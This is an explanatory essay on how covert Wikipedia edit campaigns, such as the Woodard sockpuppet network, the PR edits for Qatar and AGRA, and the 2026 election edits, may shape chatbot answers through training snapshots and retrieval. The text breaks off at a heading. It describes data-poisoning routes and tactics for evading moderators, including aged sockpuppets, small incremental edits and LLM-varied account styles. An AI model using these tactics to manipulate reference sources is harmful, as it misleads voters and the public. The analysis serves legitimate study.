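# How sustained edit campaigns on reference sites shape what language models say about people

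## How text on a reference site reaches a chatbot's answer

A reference site is a website that people and machines use to look up summary facts. Wikipedia is the best known. Others include Wikidata, its sister database of structured facts, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on stored copies of these sites, and many chatbots also look up pages when someone asks a question. A person who rewrites a politician's Wikipedia article may therefore also change what chatbots tell voters about that politician.

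Most edits are harmless, and many are improvements. An edit campaign consists of repeated edits, made by one or more people over weeks or years, that push the treatment of a subject in one direction. The editors may dislike the subject, work for the subject, or sincerely believe they are fixing a bad article. Whether their edits change a chatbot's answer depends on a series of steps, starting with how Wikipedia articles get written.

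### How editors write an article and fight over it

Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles without giving a real name or email address. Each time an editor saves a change, the software stores a new version of the page with the time and the account responsible. This revision history is public, so any reader can compare two versions and see who added which words. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about its content.

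Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, a revert is any edit that undoes another editor's work, in whole or in part. Editors who disagree and keep reverting each other are in an edit war, and being right does not excuse it. Under the three-revert rule, the policy's one fixed limit, nobody may make more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. Administrators usually block a first offender for a day. The limit applies to each person rather than each account, because some editors secretly control several accounts, known as sockpuppets. No software catches breaches automatically, so another editor has to notice them.

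The rule works best against editors who revert each other in quick succession. An editor who restores the same sentence once a week stays well under the limit. The policy also covers this slower reverting, and an administrator can block someone for it, but only if somebody watches the page long enough to see the pattern, which is unlikely on a little-read biography.

The English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators, experienced volunteers whom other editors elect in a public vote. They can block accounts, delete pages and restrict who may edit a page. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, semi-protection prevents unregistered users and unconfirmed accounts from editing. Extended confirmed protection limits editing to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have more than 500 edits, and full protection limits it to administrators. A milder setting, pending changes, accepts an edit but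 hides it from most readers until someone with reviewing rights approves it. These measures are better at stopping casual editors than patient ones with established accounts.

Disputes that nobody else can settle may go to the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers whose decisions bind other editors. The committee judges conduct and generally does not rule on content. In January 2025, it barred eight editors from Israeli–Palestinian topics because of how they had behaved, without ruling on whether their edits were accurate. After such a ban, the sentences the editor has already written stay until somebody reworks them.

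### The rules on content and on living people

Three policies govern what an article may contain. Neutral point of view requires editors to represent fairly and in proportion what reliable sources have published. Verifiability requires a citation to a reliable published source for anything that another editor challenges or is likely to challenge. No original research bars editors from adding their own analysis. The community also keeps source ratings, which record how far editors may cite particular publications. A conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages people from editing articles they have a stake in, and a separate policy requires paid editors to disclose their employer, client and affiliation. Both depend heavily on honesty, since an undisclosed paid editor looks like any other volunteer.

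Wikipedia has stricter rules for material about living people. Under its policy on biographies of living persons, as of May 2024, editors must remove contentious material immediately and without discussion if it is unsourced or poorly sourced. This applies to both flattering and damaging material, in any article or on a talk page. Whoever adds or restores a claim bears the burden of proof. Editors may not support a claim with court records or other public documents alone, or with self-published material by anyone except the subject. They should avoid contentious labels unless reliable sources commonly describe the person that way. If several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair and the politician denies it, the article may state that the allegation exists but not that the affair happened, and it should include the denial. For people who are not public figures, editors must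 seriously consider leaving out any accusation of crime that has not ended in a conviction.

Two Wikipedia provisions apply directly to edit campaigns. Editors should not edit material about someone with whom they have a significant dispute or an avowed rivalry. They should also watch for circular sourcing, in which a publication repeats a claim from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites that publication as support.

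The policy also favors editors who remove material in edit wars. Removing poorly sourced contentious material about a living person does not count toward the three-revert limit, so an editor can repeatedly delete an invented scandal from a biography without breaking that limit. But editors often disagree about what qualifies, according to the edit warring policy, and a subject's friends can claim the same exemption while removing well-sourced criticism.

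### Two routes into a model

In pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the observed text more probable. Training on a page therefore changes which words the model tends to produce, but the model does not keep the page as a file to consult later.

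Developers can get Wikipedia's text from snapshots instead of the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes complete copies of all its public wikis every month, according to its *Wikimedia Downloads* page. Each snapshot contains whatever was on a page when the software copied it, including text that editors removed soon afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated from 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia in 2021 and 2022 that about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit they undid. Fast reverts therefore keep most vandalism out of the snapshots, but not all of it. A sustained campaign depends less on when a snapshot is taken, because wording that stays on a page for six months appears in every snapshot from that period.

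Developers train models on Wikipedia's official snapshots and also on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that includes many copies of Wikipedia articles. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on models in *Dated Data*. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose versions the model has learned best.

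As expected, models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, had sharply lower perplexity on Wikipedia text from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia snapshot that the dataset included at triple weight. But the model trained on RedPajama best fitted the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training data included a snapshot from 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. Deduplication software had missed many near-identical copies. The makers of another dataset, RefinedWeb, had excluded wikipedia.org, but the researchers still found Wikipedia text in it, copied from other domains.

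These models are open, and their training data dates from 2023 or earlier. Companies that keep their data secret may filter it better now, and outsiders cannot easily check. The sample also favours famous subjects, and an obscure biography presumably has fewer copies on the web. But in all these cases, cleaning up the Wikipedia article does not change the copies on other sites.

Retrieval is the second route. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software searches for relevant documents and adds the text of some of them to the model's input before it writes its answer. The model's weights do not change. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial data service, supplies both routes, with bulk snapshots, the latest revision of any single article on request, and a live stream of every change. *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google,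 Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the service's partners. A company's name on that list does not show which kind of access it uses or for what purpose.

Pretraining and retrieval differ most in how soon an edit affects answers and how long the effect lasts. Text that enters through pretraining takes months to show up, because a developer has to collect the data, train the model and release it, and the RedPajama result suggests that the lag can run to years. The text's influence then lasts as long as people use that model, and it can pass to the next one if the developer reuses old crawls. The subject of the article can't correct the model directly. Only the developer can, by retraining it or applying a narrower patch. An edit can reach an answer through retrieval within minutes if the software reads the live page, or later if it reads a stored index. Its influence ends when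 someone changes the page and any stored index is updated. Anyone who can edit the article can make that correction, but an opponent can undo it just as quickly.

### The four links

For a campaign to change what a chatbot tells people, four things have to happen in order.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Someone adds, alters or removes text | Case records; revision histories |
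| Survival | The change stays up until software copies or fetches the page | Revision histories |
| Copying | A training set or a retrieval system takes in that version | Searches of open training data; observation of what chatbots cite |
| Effect | The answer differs from the one the model would have given without the change | Training experiments; tests with conflicting sources |

Each link in the chain needs its own evidence. A case record can prove that a public relations firm rewrote a client's article without showing whether any model picked up the new wording. The chance that an edit reaches an answer also falls with each link. If each of the last three links held half the time, only one edit in eight would reach an answer. That figure is illustrative, and a campaign improves its odds by persisting.

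The fourth link is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing how the chatbot would have answered without the edited text. An audit can find that a chatbot's answer contains a damaging claim about a living person that also appears on Wikipedia, but the claim might have come from a newspaper that Wikipedia cites, or the model might have generated it without any source. To show an effect, researchers need to ask the same question many times with the edited text and many times without it, and compare the answers. Data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training document affected a model's predictions, are a less direct way to investigate the same effect.

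Odile Farrant is an invented councillor in the invented town of Wexcombe. In 2020 auditors criticised the council's planning committee, which Farrant chaired, for careless record-keeping, but cleared every member of wrongdoing. The local paper reported both findings. The path to a chatbot's answer begins three years later, when an editor with a grudge adds one sentence to Farrant's short Wikipedia article: "In 2020, auditors criticised the planning committee that Farrant chaired." The sentence is true and has a citation.

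Another editor reverts the edit as unbalanced. The first editor restores it ten days later, the second loses interest, and the sentence stays up for eight months. Nobody has broken the three-revert rule, and the rule on poorly sourced material does not clearly apply, since the source is fine. During those months, the Foundation's snapshots include the article, a site that republishes Wikipedia copies it, and a web crawl collects that copy. Chatbots with search can fetch the live page throughout.

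Then a resident asks a chatbot who Odile Farrant is. With retrieval on, the model may well mention the audit and leave out the clearance, because the short article it retrieves does too. With retrieval off, it may have no information about a local councillor, or it may faintly associate the name with an audit. If an editor finally adds the clearance, answers that use retrieval can improve that day. Answers without retrieval will stay the same until the company releases a new model, and perhaps after that.

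### Four kinds of change

That sentence about Farrant was hard to remove because it was true. Campaigns also make other kinds of changes, and each kind affects a model differently.

A false statement is the easiest to trace. If the article claimed that Farrant took money from a developer, and no other source had said so, a chatbot repeating the claim would be strong evidence that it came from Wikipedia or one of its copies. False statements are also the main target of the living-persons policy, so they are more likely to fail at the second link unless they get a respectable-looking citation.

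Selective truths are far harder to detect than false statements. An auditor who checks a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence will mark every sentence correct. The distortion comes from what is left out and how much space each subject gets, as when an article spends half its length on one bad year. To find it, a researcher has to compare the whole answer with a fuller record of the person's life, and someone has to decide what a fair summary would contain. People will disagree about that in good faith.

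An edit to a label may change only a word or two, such as "politician" to "controversial politician" or "think tank" to "lobby group". These labels tend to appear in an article's first sentence, and also in categories and summary boxes, where there is no room for qualification. A model can learn the label and repeat it in answers unrelated to the original dispute. A single answer is weak evidence of this, so researchers have to compare many answers to measure a shift in how often the model attaches the label to the name.

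Deleting text affects the two routes very differently. If someone removes the sentence about the auditors clearing Farrant, a chatbot that reads the page loses it at once, but a model trained on many old versions of the article may still reproduce it. The findings of Cheng and colleagues suggest that deletion does little to change what a pretrained model has absorbed about a much-copied subject, though they did not test individual facts. This limits what someone can achieve by quietly stripping criticism from an article. It also limits an editor who properly removes a libel under the living-persons policy within the hour, but after a snapshot or a crawler has copied the page.

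## Documented covert campaigns on pages about people and organizations

Wikipedia's public revision histories record the first two steps in the chain, the edit and its survival. Volunteers and journalists have used these histories to trace edits for about two decades.

In an early case, in May 2005, an unregistered user posted a hoax Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. The user falsely wrote that Seigenthaler had been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The hoax stayed up for about four months, and for three weeks longer on two other reference sites that had copied it. A critic of Wikipedia used the writer's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to trace the hoax to a delivery company in Nashville, and an employee there admitted writing it as a joke on a colleague.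 Wikipedia then stopped unregistered users from creating articles and soon afterwards adopted its living-persons policy.

The "Qworty" affair of 2013 was closer to a campaign. Qworty, an experienced editor, had spent years cutting down articles about certain writers. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, examined the account's edits, and the journalist Andrew Leonard reported in Salon that it belonged to a novelist with old quarrels with some of those writers. The novelist acknowledged the account, and administrators blocked it. The edits had needed no elaborate disguise because cuts by an established editor look like routine maintenance.

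### One artist in 335 languages

Wikipedia has a separate edition for each language, with its own articles, volunteers and administrators. In late 2024, David Woodard, a little-known American artist and musician, had articles in more editions than any other subject, including every country. A volunteer who edits as Grnrchst investigated how this had happened and published the findings in August 2025 as *The article in the most languages* in the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

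Grnrchst counted 335 articles about Woodard. Editors with no apparent link to a campaign had started only six: the German article in 2010, the English one in 2014, and later those in Persian, Arabic, Punjabi and Egyptian Arabic. Grnrchst attributes nearly all the others to a network of as many as 200 accounts and even more proxies, intermediary computers that hide a user's real IP address.

An account called Swmmng appeared in June 2015 and at first wrote about Czech artists, including several relatives of Woodard's wife. Grnrchst describes much of this as good work. Then, between August 2017 and March 2019, Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages, an average of one every six days. After the first few, most were stubs of a few sentences, probably machine translated. From December 2018, unregistered users with IP addresses around the world joined in, including one in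 South Korea who created an article in Pennsylvania Dutch.

On March 11, 2019, another editor messaged Swmmng to ask about the articles. The daily creation of new articles stopped that day, and only three more appeared that year. Regular article creation resumed two years later, at first from scattered IP addresses.

The most careful phase started in December 2021. Over the next three and a half years, 183 accounts each created an article about Woodard in a different edition. Each account put a single image on its user page, made dozens of minor edits to unrelated articles, created the Woodard article, made a dozen or so more minor edits and then stopped editing. An administrator of a small edition who checked one of these accounts would have seen a newcomer with a short and harmless history. Only someone who compared editions could notice the pattern.

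The network also edited other articles. Grnrchst found Woodard's name in at least 93 articles on the English Wikipedia, including those on pliers, the brown pelican and a German motorway. In April 2020, one account added a new photograph of Woodard to Wikidata, and it immediately appeared in every Wikipedia edition whose summary boxes take their pictures from there.

Some of the edits concealed information. The English article cited a newspaper report about Woodard's trip to Nueva Germania, a settlement in Paraguay founded by German white supremacists. Someone had removed the words "Pure Aryan" from the report's title. Swmmng tried to delete a talk-page complaint about the removal, and every translation repeated the shortened title.

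Grnrchst inferred that Woodard, or someone close to Woodard, ran the network. Much of the evidence comes from photographs. Two of the accounts uploaded close-up portraits of Woodard that resemble selfies, and camera data show that one of the portraits was taken in April 2020, during the Czech lockdown. Swmmng uploaded a picture of Woodard's wife in which she has the same hair and outfit as in a publicity photograph taken two days later. Many edits also came from Prague, where Woodard had moved.

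Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigation later confirmed that the main accounts were connected, but it did not identify the person who used them. A friend or relative with a camera could have taken the photographs. Swmmng had said on Wikipedia that the picture of Woodard's wife was "not for hire". Grnrchst's article contains no reply from Woodard, who does not appear to have commented publicly.

Editors of two Wikipedia editions noticed something odd before Grnrchst did. Italian editors deleted their article because of irregularities in how it had appeared, and deleted it again after an account recreated it. Polish editors moved a nonsensical translation out of the encyclopedia, and another account wrote a replacement within a week. Neither case led to a wider search, which began only when the article existed in so many languages that people started asking about it.

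After Grnrchst posted preliminary findings, the stewards, volunteers with powers across all editions, deleted 235 articles and blocked the accounts they found. The remaining editions decided for themselves whether to delete their article. Some improved it instead, and editors in a couple of editions criticized the investigation. The full report came out on June 30, 2025, and a month later 20 articles were left. An editor of the Wikipedia in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, recalled feeling "hope and joy" that the project had gained another native speaker, before learning that the account was a sockpuppet.

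### Edits that a PR firm allegedly commissioned

Woodard's network mostly added text about someone few people would look up. Public relations firms, by contrast, usually work for well-known clients with a record of bad press.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published an investigation by the reporter Claire Wilmot alleging that Portland Communications, a large London PR firm, had paid a contractor to edit Wikipedia covertly for its clients. The Bureau's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, a summary by its editor-in-chief, cites six former Portland employees who worked on some of the edits. They said Qatar had asked the firm to edit the country's page so that readers would not immediately see criticism. Qatar was then preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup, and the deaths of migrant construction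 workers had drawn worldwide attention.

In 2012 a British member of Parliament revealed that someone at Portland had tried to remove a client's beer, Stella Artois, from a Wikipedia page about the term "wife-beater", a nickname for the drink. Portland did not deny making changes and said it had made them openly and within Wikipedia's rules. A former employee told the Bureau, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." According to the Bureau, the firm later brought in a middleman so that nobody could trace edits back to it.

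The contractor was Web3 Consulting. Seven Portland insiders said partners at the firm had used Web3's founder for about a decade, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the Bureau's findings. The Bureau linked the company to 26 sockpuppets, which Wikipedia eventually banned on suspicion of paid editing. The Bureau found that, on pages about Qatar, the accounts had added caveats to negative coverage or buried it under more favorable material. It found that they had also removed references to a British lawsuit over alleged terrorist financing that involved Qatari businessmen. Other edits served one side in Libya's power struggle, according to the Bureau.

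Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau. Portland told the Guardian that its policy is to adhere strictly to the guidelines of all social media platforms (Mantzarlis, 2026, *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*). The firm has also said that it did not endorse editing Wikipedia, that the practice was never widespread among its employees and that its current staff do not do it.

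The easiest edits to follow concern AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, a Nairobi organization that promotes commercial seeds and fertilizers to small farmers, largely with money from the Gates Foundation. The two most detailed accounts come from AGRA's critics. Timothy Wise, who wrote The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its green revolution* (2026), also wrote a study that the sockpuppet accounts removed from the page. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that has published Wise's work, produced the other account, *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. But the edits themselves are recorded in the article's revision history.

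In a 2020 Tufts University study, Wise used national farm data to argue that AGRA was failing to meet its own goals, which were to double productivity and incomes for 30 million farming households and to halve food insecurity by 2020. One sockpuppet then merged the Wikipedia article's section on goals into a new section, misspelled "Stretegy", and changed the deadline to 2021. Another deleted the "Evaluation" section, which cited Wise's study, and added a list of AGRA's own publications.

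The new date may have been correct. In late 2026, the article's introduction still gave 2020 as the deadline, while a later section gave the end of 2021, with a citation and a notice that the section was out of date. But in 2020 the change made it look as if AGRA still had time to meet a target it was about to miss.

According to U.S. Right to Know, the sockpuppets made these edits in 2020 and 2021. Editors restored the research after Wilmot's article appeared in January 2026, so it was missing for at least four years. Wikipedia had already banned the accounts by then, but nobody had reversed these edits.

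An article can also leave out criticism without any campaign. In 2022 the consulting firm Mathematica published a donor-funded evaluation that found AGRA had not met its headline goal for incomes and food security. Wise writes in The Elephant that AGRA's Wikipedia article did not mention this either, but does not claim that anyone removed it.

AGRA confirmed to Wilmot that it had hired Portland, but said that it did not know of Web3 or have any association with it, and that its policies prohibit breaking the terms of outside platforms. It told Wise that its own communications team was meant to handle any authorized updates, and that it could not account for every edit to a public page. The Gates Foundation, which had also hired Portland, did not answer Wilmot. It told Wise that it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA". Wise says it remains unclear which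 of the two clients the contractor was working for, if either. Wise also argues that edits by AGRA's own staff would have broken Wikipedia's rules, but that depends on whether they disclosed their employer.

In March 2026, Elon Musk endorsed a post on X that said the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had exposed Wikipedia as "corrupt to its core". The Bureau replied in a newsletter, *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, that its reporting had shown how difficult it is for paid editors to get away with breaking the rules. That is a reasonable description of false claims, which need a source and tend to attract attention. It fits the AGRA edits less well, because the sockpuppets mainly removed properly sourced criticism, which stayed out for years.

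### Nine accounts before an election

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a group of sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia pages about Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, details the edits to the page of Amish Shah, the party's nominee in Arizona's 1st congressional district. The report appeared in Indicator, which investigates online deception.

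On September 21, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the section on Shah's political positions. It deleted a passage that called Shah a "moderate Democrat" with a reputation for working across party lines. It replaced the passage with text about Shah speaking on a 2019 health care panel organized by the Democratic Socialists of America and Shah's past support for Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance. A week later, the account added statements that Shah's opponents had described Shah as a socialist and that Shah had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primary.

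Much of this was probably accurate. The panel took place, and Shah's Republican opponent had spoken of "Democrat socialists" in a speech on September 10. But the edits removed a description that suited Shah and added one that suited the other party. An editor with one account could fairly have asked on the talk page whether the original wording was balanced.

The rewritten text stayed up in some form for two and a half weeks, until an administrator restored the earlier version on October 8. People viewed the page about 10,800 times in that period. Administrators blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. Some of these accounts shared devices and locations, and some put the rewritten text back within minutes or hours of another account being blocked for doing so. Mantzarlis found that, in the ten weeks before the election, nine of the accounts made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive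 races. Most of those edits targeted candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win.

The new wording resembled the Republican Party's public attacks on Shah. The party's congressional campaign committee had run an advertisement calling Shah far-left and circulated video of the 2019 panel. But anyone who had seen the attacks could have copied them into Wikipedia, so the resemblance does not show that the party or a rival campaign was involved.

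If the edits reached voters through chatbots before the election, they must have done so through retrieval, because pretraining is too slow. Nobody appears to have published a record of what chatbots said about Shah during those two and a half weeks, so page views are the only measure of the text's reach.

### What helps an edit last

Alberto Fittarelli of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told the Bureau that small, incremental changes are likely to last longer. The Qatar edits were of this kind. An editor who moves a critical paragraph down the page, or adds a caveat to it, leaves the facts and citations in place. Other editors can easily miss such a change, and those who notice it may find nothing that clearly breaks a rule.

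But AGRA's page shows that an edit's size only partly explains whether it survives. In July 2021, an unregistered user replaced a long section of critiques with a defense of AGRA's policy on genetically modified crops. Editors reverted the edit the same day. Wise found it later, and Wilmot has not linked it to Web3. The sockpuppet that removed the "Evaluation" section had also deleted a whole block of criticism, but its edit survived. It used a registered account and added a list of publications that made the change look like a reorganization. Either factor might explain why the edit survived, or perhaps no editor was checking the page that day.

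How long a covert edit lasts probably depends more on how many people watch the page than on how large the edit is. Shah's page had about 600 views a day in the middle of an election campaign, and the changes lasted two and a half weeks. The changes to AGRA's page, which Wikipedia's editors rate near the bottom of their quality scale, lasted years. Some of the Woodard stubs lasted almost eight years in editions with only a handful of active volunteers. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect on a site where a change stays until someone objects.

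A few sentences about Woodard are a tiny part of a large edition, but small editions are more vulnerable. In a language with little text online, a stub may be the only text about a subject that a model or a search engine can find, and speakers of that language have few other sources to check it against. Machine translation also makes such stubs easy to write, and Woodard's network created them in languages that whoever ran it almost certainly could not read.

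Hiring outsiders does more to hide the client than to protect the edits from removal. If a PR firm pays a contractor who runs dozens of accounts, even a complete list of those accounts does not show who ordered the edits. In the AGRA case, the organization, its funder and the PR firm have all distanced themselves from the edits. In 2013, an investigation into Wiki-PR, a Texas firm that sold Wikipedia editing, led to blocks or bans on more than 250 accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation then added the disclosure rule for paid editors to its terms of use. In 2015, volunteers found 381 accounts run by a ring that extorted money from businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected.

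### How campaigns get caught

Investigators rely on three main kinds of evidence: technical data, patterns of behavior and people who talk.

A few trusted Wikipedia volunteers can see the IP addresses and browser details behind an account, and can usually tell when two supposedly unrelated accounts share a device. Proxies make this harder. Wikipedia also keeps the data for only about three months, so the method works best against a campaign that is still running, like the one on Shah's page.

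In 2007 a programmer released WikiScanner, a public website that matched the IP addresses of unregistered editors with the organizations that owned them. It caused a good deal of embarrassment, but it could not trace editors who had registered an account, so an organization could easily avoid detection by registering one.

Behavior is harder to hide. Grnrchst connected the Woodard accounts through their shared interests, their additions to each other's work and the identical style of their edit summaries, the short notes in which editors explain a change. Repeatedly restoring the same text exposed the accounts on Shah's page. This evidence does not expire, because the edits stay in the public history. But it depends on the operator being repetitive, and someone who used a language model to give each account its own interests and style would presumably leave fewer clues.

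Neither method reveals who paid for an edit. To learn that, the Bureau needed sources inside Portland, and Wilmot spent a year and a half on the investigation. Wilmot told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's public records then provided a "huge body of evidence" to corroborate their accounts. The records are a useful check because former employees may misremember or hold a grudge, but cannot alter a revision history from 2020.

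When administrators delete an article to clean up after a campaign, its revision history also disappears from public view, which can hide evidence of the campaign. Some links in Grnrchst's report no longer work for this reason, so readers can no longer check parts of the investigation.

### Why known cases are a biased sample

Wikipedia's records list almost 28,000 people who have run two or more accounts deceptively, according to Mantzarlis. The count omits an unknown number who were never caught. It also includes people with no interest in anyone's reputation, such as banned vandals who return under new names.

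The known campaigns are not typical of the unknown ones, because each had a feature that helped expose it. Woodard's network drew attention because it broke a record, and it might still be running if it had stopped at 50 languages. The accounts on Shah's page fought openly with administrators over a candidate in a close race. Wilmot had sources inside the firm. A patient editor with one account, a modest goal and no talkative colleagues would not have been exposed in any of these ways. Wilmot has said that the Web3 network is probably only the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible, but one network is not enough to estimate how many others exist.

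This also distorts any estimate of how long covert edits last. Suppose ten campaigns start on the same day. Editors undo five clumsy ones within a month, but the other five are careful and are still in place a year later. Someone who then studies only the caught campaigns may conclude that Wikipedia fixes such problems within weeks, even though the average for all ten is already more than six months and still rising.

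The published cases are also biased in the other direction. Journalists write about campaigns that succeeded for a while, or that involved famous clients and many accounts. Hardly anyone reports on an attempt that a volunteer reverted after ten minutes, though these may well be far more common. Readers of these cases could therefore overestimate how often covert editing succeeds and underestimate how long successful edits last.

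Covert campaigns are only one kind of edit campaign. Factions that argue openly under their own accounts, as on articles about Israel and Palestine, may shape far more text.

### Why edit records alone show nothing about models

Wise and Wilmot both cite AI systems' heavy use of Wikipedia as a reason to take covert editing seriously. The concern is reasonable, but neither of them tests it. Grnrchst investigated what happened on Wikipedia and did not examine any chatbot's answers.

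The AGRA edits show why the effect is hard to guess. The Wikipedia article from 2022 would not have supplied a model with Wise's study. But the model's training data could have included the study from elsewhere on the web, such as other criticism of AGRA, and might also have included copies of the article from before the edit. The deletion could therefore have changed the model's answers a great deal or not at all. Since the Bureau's report, the Wikipedia articles on both AGRA and Portland have included its allegations, so a newer model may well associate both names with covert editing.

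Researchers could start by searching open training datasets for the text of the Woodard stubs. Developers often filter out very short or poorly translated pages, so many of the 335 articles may never have been used to train a model. If they were, researchers could compare how models describe Woodard in languages that had a stub and in languages that didn't.

The answers chatbots gave about Shah in September 2026 are gone unless somebody saved them, but both versions of the page are still in its history. A researcher can give a model the September 21 version, ask what kind of Democrat Shah is, and then repeat the question with the restored text. That would measure how much reading the rewrite can change a model's answer, but not how many voters received such an answer.

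## How weak claims acquire respectable citations

The study that a sockpuppet deleted from AGRA's page had a solid citation, so any editor who noticed could have restored it. Citations settle many arguments on Wikipedia because an editor with a reliable published source is hard to overrule. Someone in a long dispute can therefore gain a lot by persuading the community to reject the publications the other side relies on, or by getting the desired claim into a publication editors already trust.

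### How editors rate a publication

Editors record source ratings on *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, usually called the perennial sources list. This information page is not a policy and covers only publications that editors have argued about repeatedly. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, counted 356 web domains on the list in September 2021. Most newspapers, books and journals have no entry, so editors judge them case by case.

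| Rating | What editors may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it for facts | The New York Times, Associated Press |
| No consensus | Cite it in some circumstances | National Review, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Avoid it as a reference for facts, with narrow exceptions | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats |
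| Blacklisted | Almost nothing, because the software rejects links to it | Natural News |

*Perennial sources list* describes a ban on using generally unreliable sources for information about living people. A single decision to rate a publication generally unreliable can therefore exclude it from every article about a living person.

A challenge to a publication usually starts on a public noticeboard. If it is serious, an editor opens a request for comment, a structured discussion that anyone can join and typically runs for about a month. Participants choose one of four ratings and give their reasons. The ratings range from "generally reliable" to one for sources that publish falsehoods and that editors should stop using. An experienced editor who took no part then decides which view has consensus, weighing the arguments as well as how many people support each view, and someone enters the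 result on the list.

In 2017 a discussion of this kind made the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, the first deprecated source. Wikipedia editors concluded that it had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Editors have usually borrowed that wording in later proposals, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page.

When a source gets a new rating, articles that already cite it stay the same until somebody edits them. The software warns editors who try to add a citation to a deprecated source, but volunteers have to deal with the old citations by finding a better source, marking the sentence as needing one, or deleting the sentence along with its citation.

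David Gerard, an administrator since 2004, is one of the most active of these volunteers. In *Reliable Sources* (2024), a long, critical essay about Gerard, the pseudonymous blogger tracingwoodgrains writes that he made more than 50,000 such edits over about five years, sometimes changing dozens of articles within minutes. Other editors complained that Gerard paid too little attention to what he was deleting. Gerard defended the practice, and according to the essay, the complaints had no effect.

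Removing citations to a low-rated outlet in bulk can distort a biography even if the outlet's rating is right. Suppose a politician answered an accusation only in an interview with that outlet. Deleting the citation may remove the answer and leave the accusation, which came from a better newspaper. Under the living-persons policy, editors should include denials, but an editor working through hundreds of articles is unlikely to know that one existed.

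Editors have also deprecated a broadcaster by accident. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, in 2019 they deprecated a group of sites associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including 112 Ukraine, which nobody had explicitly discussed. After somebody pointed this out in 2020, editors held another discussion and rated it "generally unreliable".

### What the ratings have changed

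Wikipedia has become much stricter about its sources. Baigutanova and colleagues used software to pick out sentences that need a citation, such as those containing statistics. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of these sentences that lacked one fell by about 20 percentage points, to less than 40%.

Baigutanova and colleagues also tracked 54 domains that editors had deprecated or blacklisted. Before the editors' list existed, 0.95% of English Wikipedia articles cited at least one of these domains. By March 2022 the figure was 0.17%. The share of articles citing sites on an outside list of 791 false, misleading or satirical news sites stayed at 0.65%. This suggests that editors were acting on their own list, and had not simply become warier of bad websites in general.

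The timing of removals supports the same conclusion. In the year before a domain received one of the two lowest ratings, a citation to it typically lasted 146 days before someone removed it. In the year after, it lasted 45 days. These figures leave out the Daily Mail and The Sun, whose status editors had disputed many times, so they miss some of the hardest cases. The list cannot explain the whole improvement, because the share of risky citations on the most-read articles began to fall in 2016, two years before an editor created the list.

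None of this shows that articles became more accurate. The researchers measured whether editors removed publications that editors had already condemned, and they acknowledge they could not tell whether a cited source supports the sentence it follows. A weak claim with a citation to a good newspaper would count as a success on both of their measures. Readers rarely catch such cases either, since only 0.3% of visitors click on a citation, according to earlier work the researchers cite.

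Biographies make up around 30% of articles. They have plenty of citations, but their share of risky ones is among the highest of any topic. The odds that an article's share of risky citations fell over the decade were almost ten times as high for the most-viewed pages as for random ones. A little-known person's biography gets less attention than those popular pages.

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson traces a longer history in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023). In its early years, Wikipedia often treated fringe ideas such as homeopathy as one side of an open debate. It now tends to call them pseudoscience in the first lines of their articles. The neutrality policy stayed much the same, but editors came to read it differently. "Neutral" could mean giving each side a fair hearing or following the weight of mainstream sources. The second reading tended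 to win early disputes. Editors who preferred the first were sanctioned or gave up and left, which made the next dispute easier for their opponents to win.

Steinsson argues that this process made the encyclopedia better, which is hard to deny for medicine and conspiracy theories. But the process does not depend on the winners being right. Editors with a mistaken view of a politician could drive out their opponents in the same way, and the articles would look just as settled afterwards.

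### Who decides, and in whose favor

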